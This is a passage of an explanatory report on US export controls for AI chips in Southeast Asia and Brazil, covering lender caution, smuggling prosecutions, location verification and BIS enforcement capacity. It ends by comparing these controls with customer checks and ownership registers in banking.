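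The November rule is much less strict, since it lets a data centre rent such companies up to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, without a licence. A Chinese-owned retailer that wanted to rent 50 H100s to answer customers' questions would use about 7% of the threshold:

50 × 15,800 = 790,000

If the retailer were the data centre's only such customer, the data centre would need no licence, but under the sellers' condition it would have to turn the retailer away or lose its chip supply. This is de-risking in the full sense, because the sellers are refusing a class of customers that the law allows.

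The likely reason is that a limit of zero is easier to check than a limit of 760. After delivery, a seller can't see how many chips a data centre rents to each customer, yet it could face penalties if it had reason to expect a breach. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that BIS presumes an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it.

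Some of this caution came before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. Ten days later, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported Nvidia's warning that customers who served Chinese clients could face lawsuits. By the end of the month, Nvidia was asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a report in The Information.

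Asking for a customer list is the kind of individual check that FATF wants banks to make instead of refusing a class of customers. But Nvidia can also use the list to favour neoclouds with no Chinese customers, and it would lose little by doing so because it has more orders than it can fill.

### Lenders look at the tenants

Banks have also reacted quickly. According to press reports, lenders have delayed, questioned or declined to join six loans worth about $11.5 billion in total.

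| Borrower | Site | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Delayed it and added export-control terms |
| Zankore | Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | None named | Stopped sharing out the loan while they ask about licences |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea | about $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Asked whether the site needs a licence |
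| Aolani | Company based in Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reconsidering |
| Digital Halo | Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | A credit fund stepped back |

*New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, covers Zankore and PaleBlueDot, and *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) covers GMI Cloud. Faisal, summarising Bloomberg, covers the other three. Most of the information comes from unnamed people close to the deals. None of the reports describes a cancelled loan.

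Five of the six borrowers have or expect a large Chinese customer. PaleBlueDot is an American company building in a country that BIS did not name, yet its lenders are worried about Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. The law firm Katten has told clients that the main risk is a data centre's mix of customers rather than its location. Judging data centres by their customers is more precise than refusing everyone in Malaysia, and it follows the rule fairly closely, since the control on data centres applies everywhere.

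The best evidence so far of a cost caused by the country list comes from Zankore, a company backed by Nokia, Nvidia and the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The lenders Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank are asking whether Nvidia's chips can legally go to Indonesia at all, and what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. They are also asking about remote access, so it isn't certain that the list is the cause.

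The new loan terms pass much of the risk to the borrower. Citigroup and JPMorgan made Bridge responsible for complying with American export rules, and a breach could let the lenders declare a default. The banks had a specific reason to be careful with this borrower, because Bridge used to supply Megaspeed, the company accused of passing chips to China (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may also require a licence before they release money for chips.

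Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on 24 November that lenders and operators would probably stay wary even if Washington reversed the rule the next day, because they had seen how far American policy could reach. This forecast resembles what Lagarda and Verastegui found after FATF delistings, when countries regained only part of the money they had lost.

### Which customers would go first?

Reporters cover large loans, but not a university that can't get a quote for 64 chips. The claims below about small buyers in the five countries are therefore inferences from the economics of de-risking.

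Take a reseller that makes a 5% margin on chips costing $40,000 each. On an order for 64 chips it earns:

64 × $40,000 × 5% = $128,000

If the ownership checks and licence application cost $100,000, and the reseller expects a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 million penalty, its expected costs are $150,000 and it should refuse an order that earns less than that. An order for 4,000 chips earns $8 million, so the reseller would accept it even if the checks cost five times as much and the penalty were 20 times as likely. Like the bank, the reseller would therefore turn away a small, honest customer and serve a larger, riskier one.

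Small cloud firms look the most exposed. They buy enough chips to need a licence and careful checks by the seller, but they bring in too little to pay for much legal work. Their own customers change often, so a seller can't be sure that this year's customer list will be right next year. A start-up with a dozen foreign investors may also struggle to show who ultimately owns it, even if none of them is Chinese.

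Universities can reassure sellers more easily, because their ownership is clear and they usually use computing power openly. But their orders are small, and a research group may have Chinese students or partners who worry a cautious seller. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted such small orders in Malaysia from licensing, but the November rule does not.

Chinese-owned companies with a harmless use for the chips are in the worst position. They already need a licence to buy advanced chips, and if the sellers' reported condition becomes common, they will also lose the small rentals that the rule allows. A Chinese logistics company in Thailand could lose its cloud account without anyone asking what it runs.

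Some small customers who rent chips may benefit for a while from the capacity that Chinese companies leave behind. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), data centres in Asia are offering this capacity to American buyers. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's top chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

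The price is weak evidence about the rule, though. It comes from Liquid Compute, a start-up building a market for computing power, and it had begun to fall in October. It was also still 58% higher than a year earlier. New chips remain scarce. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A small firm that needs a licence before it can get a loan and place an order, and waits three months for it, could wait nine months to a year in total.

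### The cost to the five countries

Malaysia has the most at stake among the Southeast Asian countries. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled. He expects projects that rely on Chinese customers to struggle to raise money.

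Nobody publishes figures on how much of the region's data center industry serves Chinese companies. The French bank Natixis estimates that they use 32% of working capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Its estimate for Malaysia and Thailand is more than 45%, while other analysts put Malaysia's share at 30–45%.

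An operator that loses a Chinese tenant still has to pay for the building, the electricity it reserved and the interest on its loans. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that customers had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of power in advance, expecting Chinese demand to cover the cost. He is one anonymous source, and the operator of a delayed project can still find another tenant.

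Local banks will bear part of the cost. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, or about $15 billion, of the $48 billion in shared loans that the region's data centres have raised since 2023. Garcia Herrero counts only $3.6 billion of lending to projects that get over 80% of their revenue from China-linked sources, but says this is an underestimate because data are scarce. Some American investors will lose too, since US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling them.

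Malaysia's largest bank, Maybank, is reviewing its loans, but the head of its investment bank expects strong investment to continue into 2027, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026). Bankers told Reuters much the same about the region. Asia-Pacific data centres had borrowed $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, but the rule took effect only near the end of 2026. Figures for early 2027 will be a better test of its effect on borrowing.

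All six loans are in Asia. Brazil has a smaller industry, and its main documented burden so far is the licence requirement. Lenders there could become more cautious too, but that is a guess.

### Could buyers switch to Huawei?

Critics of American chip controls often warn that the controls will push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Malaysia came close in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. BIS had warned the same month that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States. A company that switched to avoid the licence requirement might therefore get into more serious trouble.

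Huawei also has a supply problem. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of its Ascend 950DT and a rival Chinese chip at about 55% to 75% below that of an H100. Replacing 1,000 H100s would therefore take about 2,200 to 4,000 of these chips, plus extra electricity and work to move software. Chinese developers want the same chips. By the estimates she cites, China rents 23% of its computing power abroad, and two-thirds of that overseas demand is in Southeast Asia, or roughly 15% of the total. If Chinese companies lose much of that, they will need more of Huawei's output at home, leaving less to sell to Malaysia or Brazil. A large move to Huawei is possible later, but since November it has been predicted and has not happened.

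## How do chips and computing power reach barred users through intermediaries?

A company that American rules bar from buying advanced chips can get them through a trader who ships them on from another country, or through a front company that hides the real buyer. It can also rent chips in a foreign data centre, which was usually legal until November 2026. Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought cases over billions of dollars' worth of servers, all concerning smuggled hardware rather than rental.

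### Re-export, front companies and rental

In a re-export, the original seller may deliver the chips in good faith to a real company at a real address in a country such as Malaysia, and that company then sends them on to China without a licence.

A sale to a front company is false from the start. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced such a case in Florida in November 2025. The alleged front, Janford Realtor, had never sold any property. Prosecutors say the defendants got 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China before agents stopped two more shipments. A front company outside China usually also has to re-export the chips to get them there.

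Barred users can rent chips without smuggling them. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. They used about 300 rented servers in a Malaysian data centre to train a model on the data on the drives. If each server held eight H100s, as is common, they used 2,400 chips, about three times what a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

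| Route | Where the chips end up | What the seller may not know | Legal before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-export to China | China | The final destination | No, without a licence |
| Front company | Usually China | The real buyer | No, if the real buyer needed a licence |
| Rental | A data centre in another country | Who uses the chips | Usually |

### Megaspeed

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the news just before BIS issued its November rule. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces it to a company founded in 2015 as 7Road International, which Bloomberg described as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. It took its present name in March 2023. According to the Associated Press (2026), its assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. It had no revenue in 2023 and over $294 million in 2024.

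Reports differ on how much Nvidia equipment Megaspeed bought. Liang cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth up to November 2025, making it the largest buyer in South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. Both figures could be right, because a deal can include equipment that never arrives. Neither shows how many chips reached China.

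The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked about it, so Nvidia's own checks were apparently not enough to end the sales.

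The handover of the Megaspeed inquiry to the Justice Department is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) compiles New York Times reporting that relied on unnamed officials. They said that Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, and that the staff declined to meet. The Commerce Department later paused its work at the Justice Department's request, according to the same reporting. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that senior House Democrats asked for the records by 1 December and that the official statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

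Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025. The account that its Ministry of Home Affairs gives in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) shows why such cases are slow. Companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations, but the evidence was in other countries. The police asked for American help in getting information from Super Micro, the American server maker, and say they received little.

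In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that American intelligence agencies suspected the same former Megaspeed executive, who was close to him, of passing information to Beijing. China has denied trying to ensnare him. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, saying that advice from senior American officials had satisfied its board that he posed no security risk. The company is continuing its internal investigation, has set up a board committee on export controls and is looking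 for a chief compliance officer. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission is examining whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November, so suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules and should expect to be refused one. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that diversion took place.

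Nobody faced public charges over Megaspeed until December 8, 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei "Sam" Shao, announced in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that he allegedly conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China while acting for Megaspeed. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and in November 2026 it promised to cooperate and to have an American law firm count its chips.

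Shao's two co-defendants used to work with Super Micro, the company Singapore had been asking about since July 2025. American investigators kept their evidence secret while they prepared charges, perhaps for good reasons, but Singapore closed its case against the former chief executive without that evidence. A few months later, BIS listed Singapore as a diversion risk.

### The other prosecutions

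According to the November joint statement, 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table gives the largest cases, two smaller ones and Singapore's main case.

| Case | Value of goods | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (United States) | About $2.5 billion | One guilty plea in October 2026; charges against three others |
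| Owner of a Californian technology company | More than $300 million | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, plus the shipments agents stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Purchases for shipment through Thailand | Millions of dollars | Three people charged in March 2026 |
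| Servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia | About $390 million | Three men charged with fraud in February 2025 |

The three defendants in the Super Micro case worked for or with the company, which is not charged. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* named co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

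According to the indictment, Sun helped display dummy servers to a Commerce Department inspector in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. An inspection that only counts servers is therefore easy to pass.

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment on which the defendant has not yet been tried. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the shipments through Thailand and says the three defendants tried to buy the chips from a Californian supplier. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four people and four companies. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", so it prosecutes people for lying about where the servers were going, an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

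EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds South-East Asian transit points across the five American prosecutions it reviews. That gives BIS some grounds for naming countries there, though the rule contains no country-by-country evidence. None of the cases in the table involves Brazil. Several began with a buyer in California, Texas or Florida, although the United States is not on the list.

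### How many chips get through?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They started with public evidence about smuggling deals, but the range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions about unreported smuggling.

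The Financial Times reached a figure in another way in July 2025. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews, it estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months. At $40,000 a chip, that is:

$1 billion ÷ $40,000 = 25,000 chips

At that pace, 100,000 chips would arrive in a year. This is close to the think tank's central estimate, but both figures rely partly on dealers and documents that reporters happened to find. At the same price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would amount to about 62,000 chips over roughly two years, though the true number is probably lower because a server's price also covers other parts. One alleged conspiracy could therefore account for a large share of all the smuggling, so estimates based on a handful of known cases depend heavily on whether they include the largest one.

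The estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 are spread among many buyers. If they were all H100s in one place, they would make almost nine clusters of 16,000, each big enough for a large training run. Legal sales may now be larger than smuggling. EconoTimes has reported that American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, about six times the smuggling estimate, though companies may not ship all of them. Smuggling matters most for chips that BIS still refuses to license, such as Nvidia's newest.

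### When one route closes

Research on tax havens offers the clearest financial evidence that illicit flows move elsewhere when governments put pressure on only some countries. In 2009 the G20 governments threatened havens with sanctions unless they signed treaties to share information about bank customers. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that when a haven signed a treaty with another country, the haven's deposits from that country fell by about 11%. Much of the money went to havens that had signed fewer treaties, and the total held in havens hardly changed.

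Chips are harder to move than bank deposits, so trade with Russia since 2022 is a better comparison. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) used monthly trade data for individual products. It found that after Western countries restricted exports to Russia, their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped, and rose more for sanctioned goods than for others. General economic growth in the three countries would not produce that difference. All three are in a customs union with Russia, so goods that reach them can cross into Russia with few checks.

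The rerouted trade was still small beside what Russia had lost. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose from about €0.26 billion in 2021 to €2.7 billion in 2023, while those to Russia fell from about €89 billion to €38 billion. Even if every extra euro's worth of goods went on to Russia, Kyrgyzstan replaced only about 5% of the loss:

2.4 ÷ 51 = 0.05

But these totals include cars, machinery and consumer goods. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, and an international group of sanctions experts looked only at the items Russia's armed forces needed most, chiefly electronics. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported just 10% less of them than before the full-scale invasion, largely through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia wanted these items badly enough to pay extra, and they are small and valuable, as AI chips are.

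A control that only diverts trade can still leave the target with fewer goods for its money, because diverted goods can cost more. The Bank of Finland's researchers on emerging economies found that the price of export-controlled goods from China rose by about 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for buyers elsewhere. If smuggled chips cost a Chinese developer 50% more, a fixed budget buys a third fewer of them.

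### Will a sixth country take over?

Smugglers can replace a re-export route quickly. They need a freight company, a warehouse and a buyer with plausible papers, all of which exist in dozens of countries that BIS did not name. Front companies are even easier to move, because registering one takes days in many places. Data centres that rent to Chinese customers are slower to move, because they need land, electricity and years of construction. Moving would not help them anyway, because the November rule restricts large rentals to these customers in every country.

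The country list therefore has the most effect on the trade that can most easily move to other countries. Suppose 100,000 chips a year reach China illegally, 80,000 of them through the five named countries. If licensing blocks half of those 80,000, BIS can report that it has stopped 40,000. But if smugglers then send 30,000 through other countries, the number reaching China falls by only 10,000. A government that measures the fall by counting refusals and seizures in the listed countries would overstate it by 30,000.

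Such displacement may already have happened once. From November 2023 exporters needed licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but not for Singapore or Malaysia. Over the next two years, Megaspeed's purchases through Singapore and Malaysia grew enormously. The timing fits displacement, but honest companies were also building data centres in Malaysia then, because it had cheap land and electricity close to Singapore.

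Barred users could also exploit the exemption for American-owned buyers. A front company in Florida with a Malaysian subsidiary could appear to qualify, unless the exporter finds out who is behind it. EconoTimes reports that a group of senators wrote to the Commerce Department on 12 November about a related gap involving the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS can respond in two ways when smugglers move to an unlisted country. The Secretary of Commerce can quickly add a sixth country to the list, but will usually learn that this is needed only after the chips have gone. BIS could also require licences everywhere, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Smugglers would then have no unlisted country to use, but officials would also have to process licence applications for sales to Germany and Japan, and the political objections of 2025 would return.

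Electricity use could give an earlier warning. With cooling and the rest of the server, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need:

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

If a country imports that many chips in a year but its data centres add only 50 megawatts of demand, most of the chips are in storage or have left the country. Customs records and power companies' figures are accurate enough to reveal a gap of that size, but not a missing shipment of 400 chips.

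### Following the chip

Location verification would check where a chip is, regardless of the country listed in its paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have it before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it.

One proposed method depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures the time the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts a limit on the distance:

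300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds can't be in China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up enough to make it seem nearer. The check gives only a rough distance, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China and reveals little about the owner's business.

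The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed this test because they had no chip with the right key. But a smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could have another machine respond for it. Chips that are switched off, disconnected or broken don't respond at all. If 1% of 500,000 exported chips stopped responding in a month, BIS would have 5,000 cases to look into, and most would probably be innocent. Chips already sold may need new software before they can take part, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

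Nvidia has objected to compulsory controls built into its chips, arguing that a "kill switch" or back door would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. A location check doesn't have to be able to switch a chip off, but foreign customers may not believe that. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips and mentioned the American proposals to track chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are. The software shows that tracking is feasible and helps honest owners who fear theft, but smugglers would choose not to use it.

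Location checks would work best against re-export, and they would also catch a front company once its chips reached China. They would not detect rental, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor is still where its owner said it would be.

### Can BIS enforce the rules?

All of these measures need staff to follow up on the results. In 2024, BIS had a budget of about $191 million for export controls on every kind of product. The alleged Super Micro scheme was worth 13 times as much. Grunewald and Fist reported that a single BIS export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. If that officer visited one of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects each week, visiting them all would take more than two years, even with no time spent on other countries. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also describes the agency as short of money for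 this work.

The joint statement counters that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all exports, and a few large settlements can account for most of such an increase, so it is weak evidence of how many smugglers BIS catches. The 17 defendants are better evidence of enforcement effort. However, most of those cases became public a year or more after the chips started moving, and a criminal conviction does not recover the chips.

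New licence requirements could make the shortage worse. Officials would have to read each application from countries such as Singapore or Brazil, including many from legitimate universities and companies, which would leave less time for inspections. Licensing can still help investigators by giving them a signed statement of where each chip should be, but only if someone later checks whether the chip is there.

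BIS could get more information without hiring many inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report smuggling a share of the fines. The US Treasury already runs a similar scheme for money laundering. An employee who has seen dummy servers arrive knows more than a visiting inspector could find out in a day, and the reward would also apply outside the five countries.

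Other governments can also supply evidence that BIS lacks. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that the two countries are setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American controls. This is a notable change for Singapore, which doesn't enforce those controls itself. If the mechanism lets police match Singapore's export declarations with American sales records and Malaysian arrivals, they could trace a server without waiting months for each reply.

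## What has checking customers achieved in banking?

Customer checks have given investigators a huge archive of financial records, which American tax investigators search in nearly all their cases. There is much less evidence that the checks stop criminals from opening accounts or buying companies to hide behind. In the largest test of the rules, firms that sell companies failed to ask for proper identification in nearly half their replies.

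### How a bank checks a customer

Take a furniture importer that wants an account at a bank in Chicago. The bank first identifies the company from its registration papers, and then looks for its beneficial owners. These are usually people who own at least 25% of the company or control it in some other way. Suppose a holding company owns half of the importer, and a woman in Cyprus owns 60% of the holding company. Her indirect share is:

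60% × 50% = 30%

The bank therefore has to find out who she is. If five cousins each owned 20%, none of them would reach the threshold, and the bank would have to work out whether one of them was really in charge.

Next, the bank rates the customer's risk from its country, its line of business, how much cash it handles and whether its owners have political connections. A high rating means more questions, such as where the owner's money came from, and closer monitoring. The bank's software then compares the account's activity with what the bank expected. If the importer said it would pay suppliers in Vietnam but starts receiving large round sums from Dubai, the software raises an alert and an employee investigates.

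If the employee can't find an innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's FinCEN without telling the customer. The bank is supposed to keep its customer information up to date, but American banks no longer have to repeat the ownership check each time a customer opens another account. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that, since February 2026, banks may limit the check to when a customer opens a first account, when they have reason to doubt what they were told, and when their own risk procedures call for it.

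### Emails to 3,773 sellers of companies

A shell company exists on paper but has no staff, products or services. Most have lawful uses, such as holding shares in other businesses. But if nobody recorded who bought the company, the police can trace dirty money to it but no further. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether the firms that sell these companies ask who the buyer is.

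The researchers posed as 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions made the customer look riskier, cited the rules or offered extra money. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the version sent.

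A reply passed only if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo document, such as a passport. By that standard, 48% of replies failed, and 22% asked for no identification. The table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms, and gives results as shares of all emails sent.

| Email | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
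|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Cited FATF's rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Cited the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra for secrecy | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Official contracts in a very corrupt country | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Muslim charities, from a country linked to terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

More firms ignored the email when it suggested a corruption risk, but those that replied were no more careful, although the rules call for extra checks on such customers. The would-be terrorist financier had a harder time, mostly because firms did not reply. Some firms avoided risky customers, much as banks do when they de-risk, but few examined them more closely.

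Most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. The researchers sent a follow-up to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, and 91% of those outside the American sample did not answer that either.

Reminding firms of FATF's rule made no measurable difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. In a separate American sample, the researchers named the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which firms had more reason to fear. The share of firms offering a company without any identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, but the share asking for certified identification stayed at 0.4%, and more firms failed to reply. Mentioning the IRS apparently discouraged some sales but did not lead the remaining firms to check customers.

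Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in tax havens were an exception because they did respond when an email invoked international law.

### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Findley and his co-authors also calculated that, to get one offer of an untraceable company, a customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or only 7.8 in rich ones. American firms that specialise in setting up companies did worse than firms in every other country with enough emails to rank, except Kenya. Ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification.

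Regulation is the most likely reason. Several havens license the firms that sell companies, require them to keep identity documents and inspect their files, while the United States did not license such firms. Poor countries also did better than rich ones, so the checks can't be too expensive for a rich country to enforce.

The results also show that a country's general reputation can be a poor guide to how well its firms carry out one particular check. No firm in the Cayman Islands or the United Arab Emirates offered an untraceable company, yet FATF later put both on its grey list. FATF assesses much more than company sales, so the listings may still have been justified. But a foreign bank that relied on the list would have been more suspicious of a Cayman company than of one from Delaware, where it was easier to hide the owner.

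The experiment is now old, and the researchers collected offers without buying anything. A firm that seemed lax in its first email might have asked for a passport before taking payment. But the researchers asked each firm directly which documents it needed, and prompted those that dodged the question, so later checks probably explain only some of the failures.

### Government registers of owners

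A government can also record who owns each company itself, so that police and banks don't have to rely on the firm that sold the company. In 2012 Findley and his co-authors knew of only one company registry, in Jersey, that held this information. The European Union told its members to set up such registers in 2015, and in 2018 it required them to open the registers to the public. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) cites as an example of the benefits the group's Czech branch, which used Slovakia's open register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

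The EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to the registers in November 2022, ruling that it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries promptly closed their registers to the public, including journalists. The court went further in a September ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), which held that governments may not publish shareholders' personal details online unless users have to meet some condition, such as showing a legitimate interest.

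The EU's current rules, adopted in 2024, open the registers to people with such an interest. The rules presume that this includes journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering, as well as people who may do business with the company they are looking up. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed rules into law, and in September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 of the 27 for failing to confirm that they had. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that by late November only Austria had moved to a working system, with decisions due in 12 working days. Some of the others, including France and Luxembourg, already had a version of this access. Britain, outside the EU, still lets anyone search its register for free.

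The United States has gone in the opposite direction. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and the register opened in January 2024. It was open to the authorities and, with the company's consent, to banks. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies. *Illicit Finance* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, puts the number of companies covered at about 32.5 million before the exemption and 124,000 after it.

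FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the duty a "burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN also said it would delete what Americans had already filed. In March the register held about 16.4 million reports, only 15,000 of them from foreign companies, so the deletion will remove nearly everything:

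15,000 ÷ 16,400,000 = 0.09%

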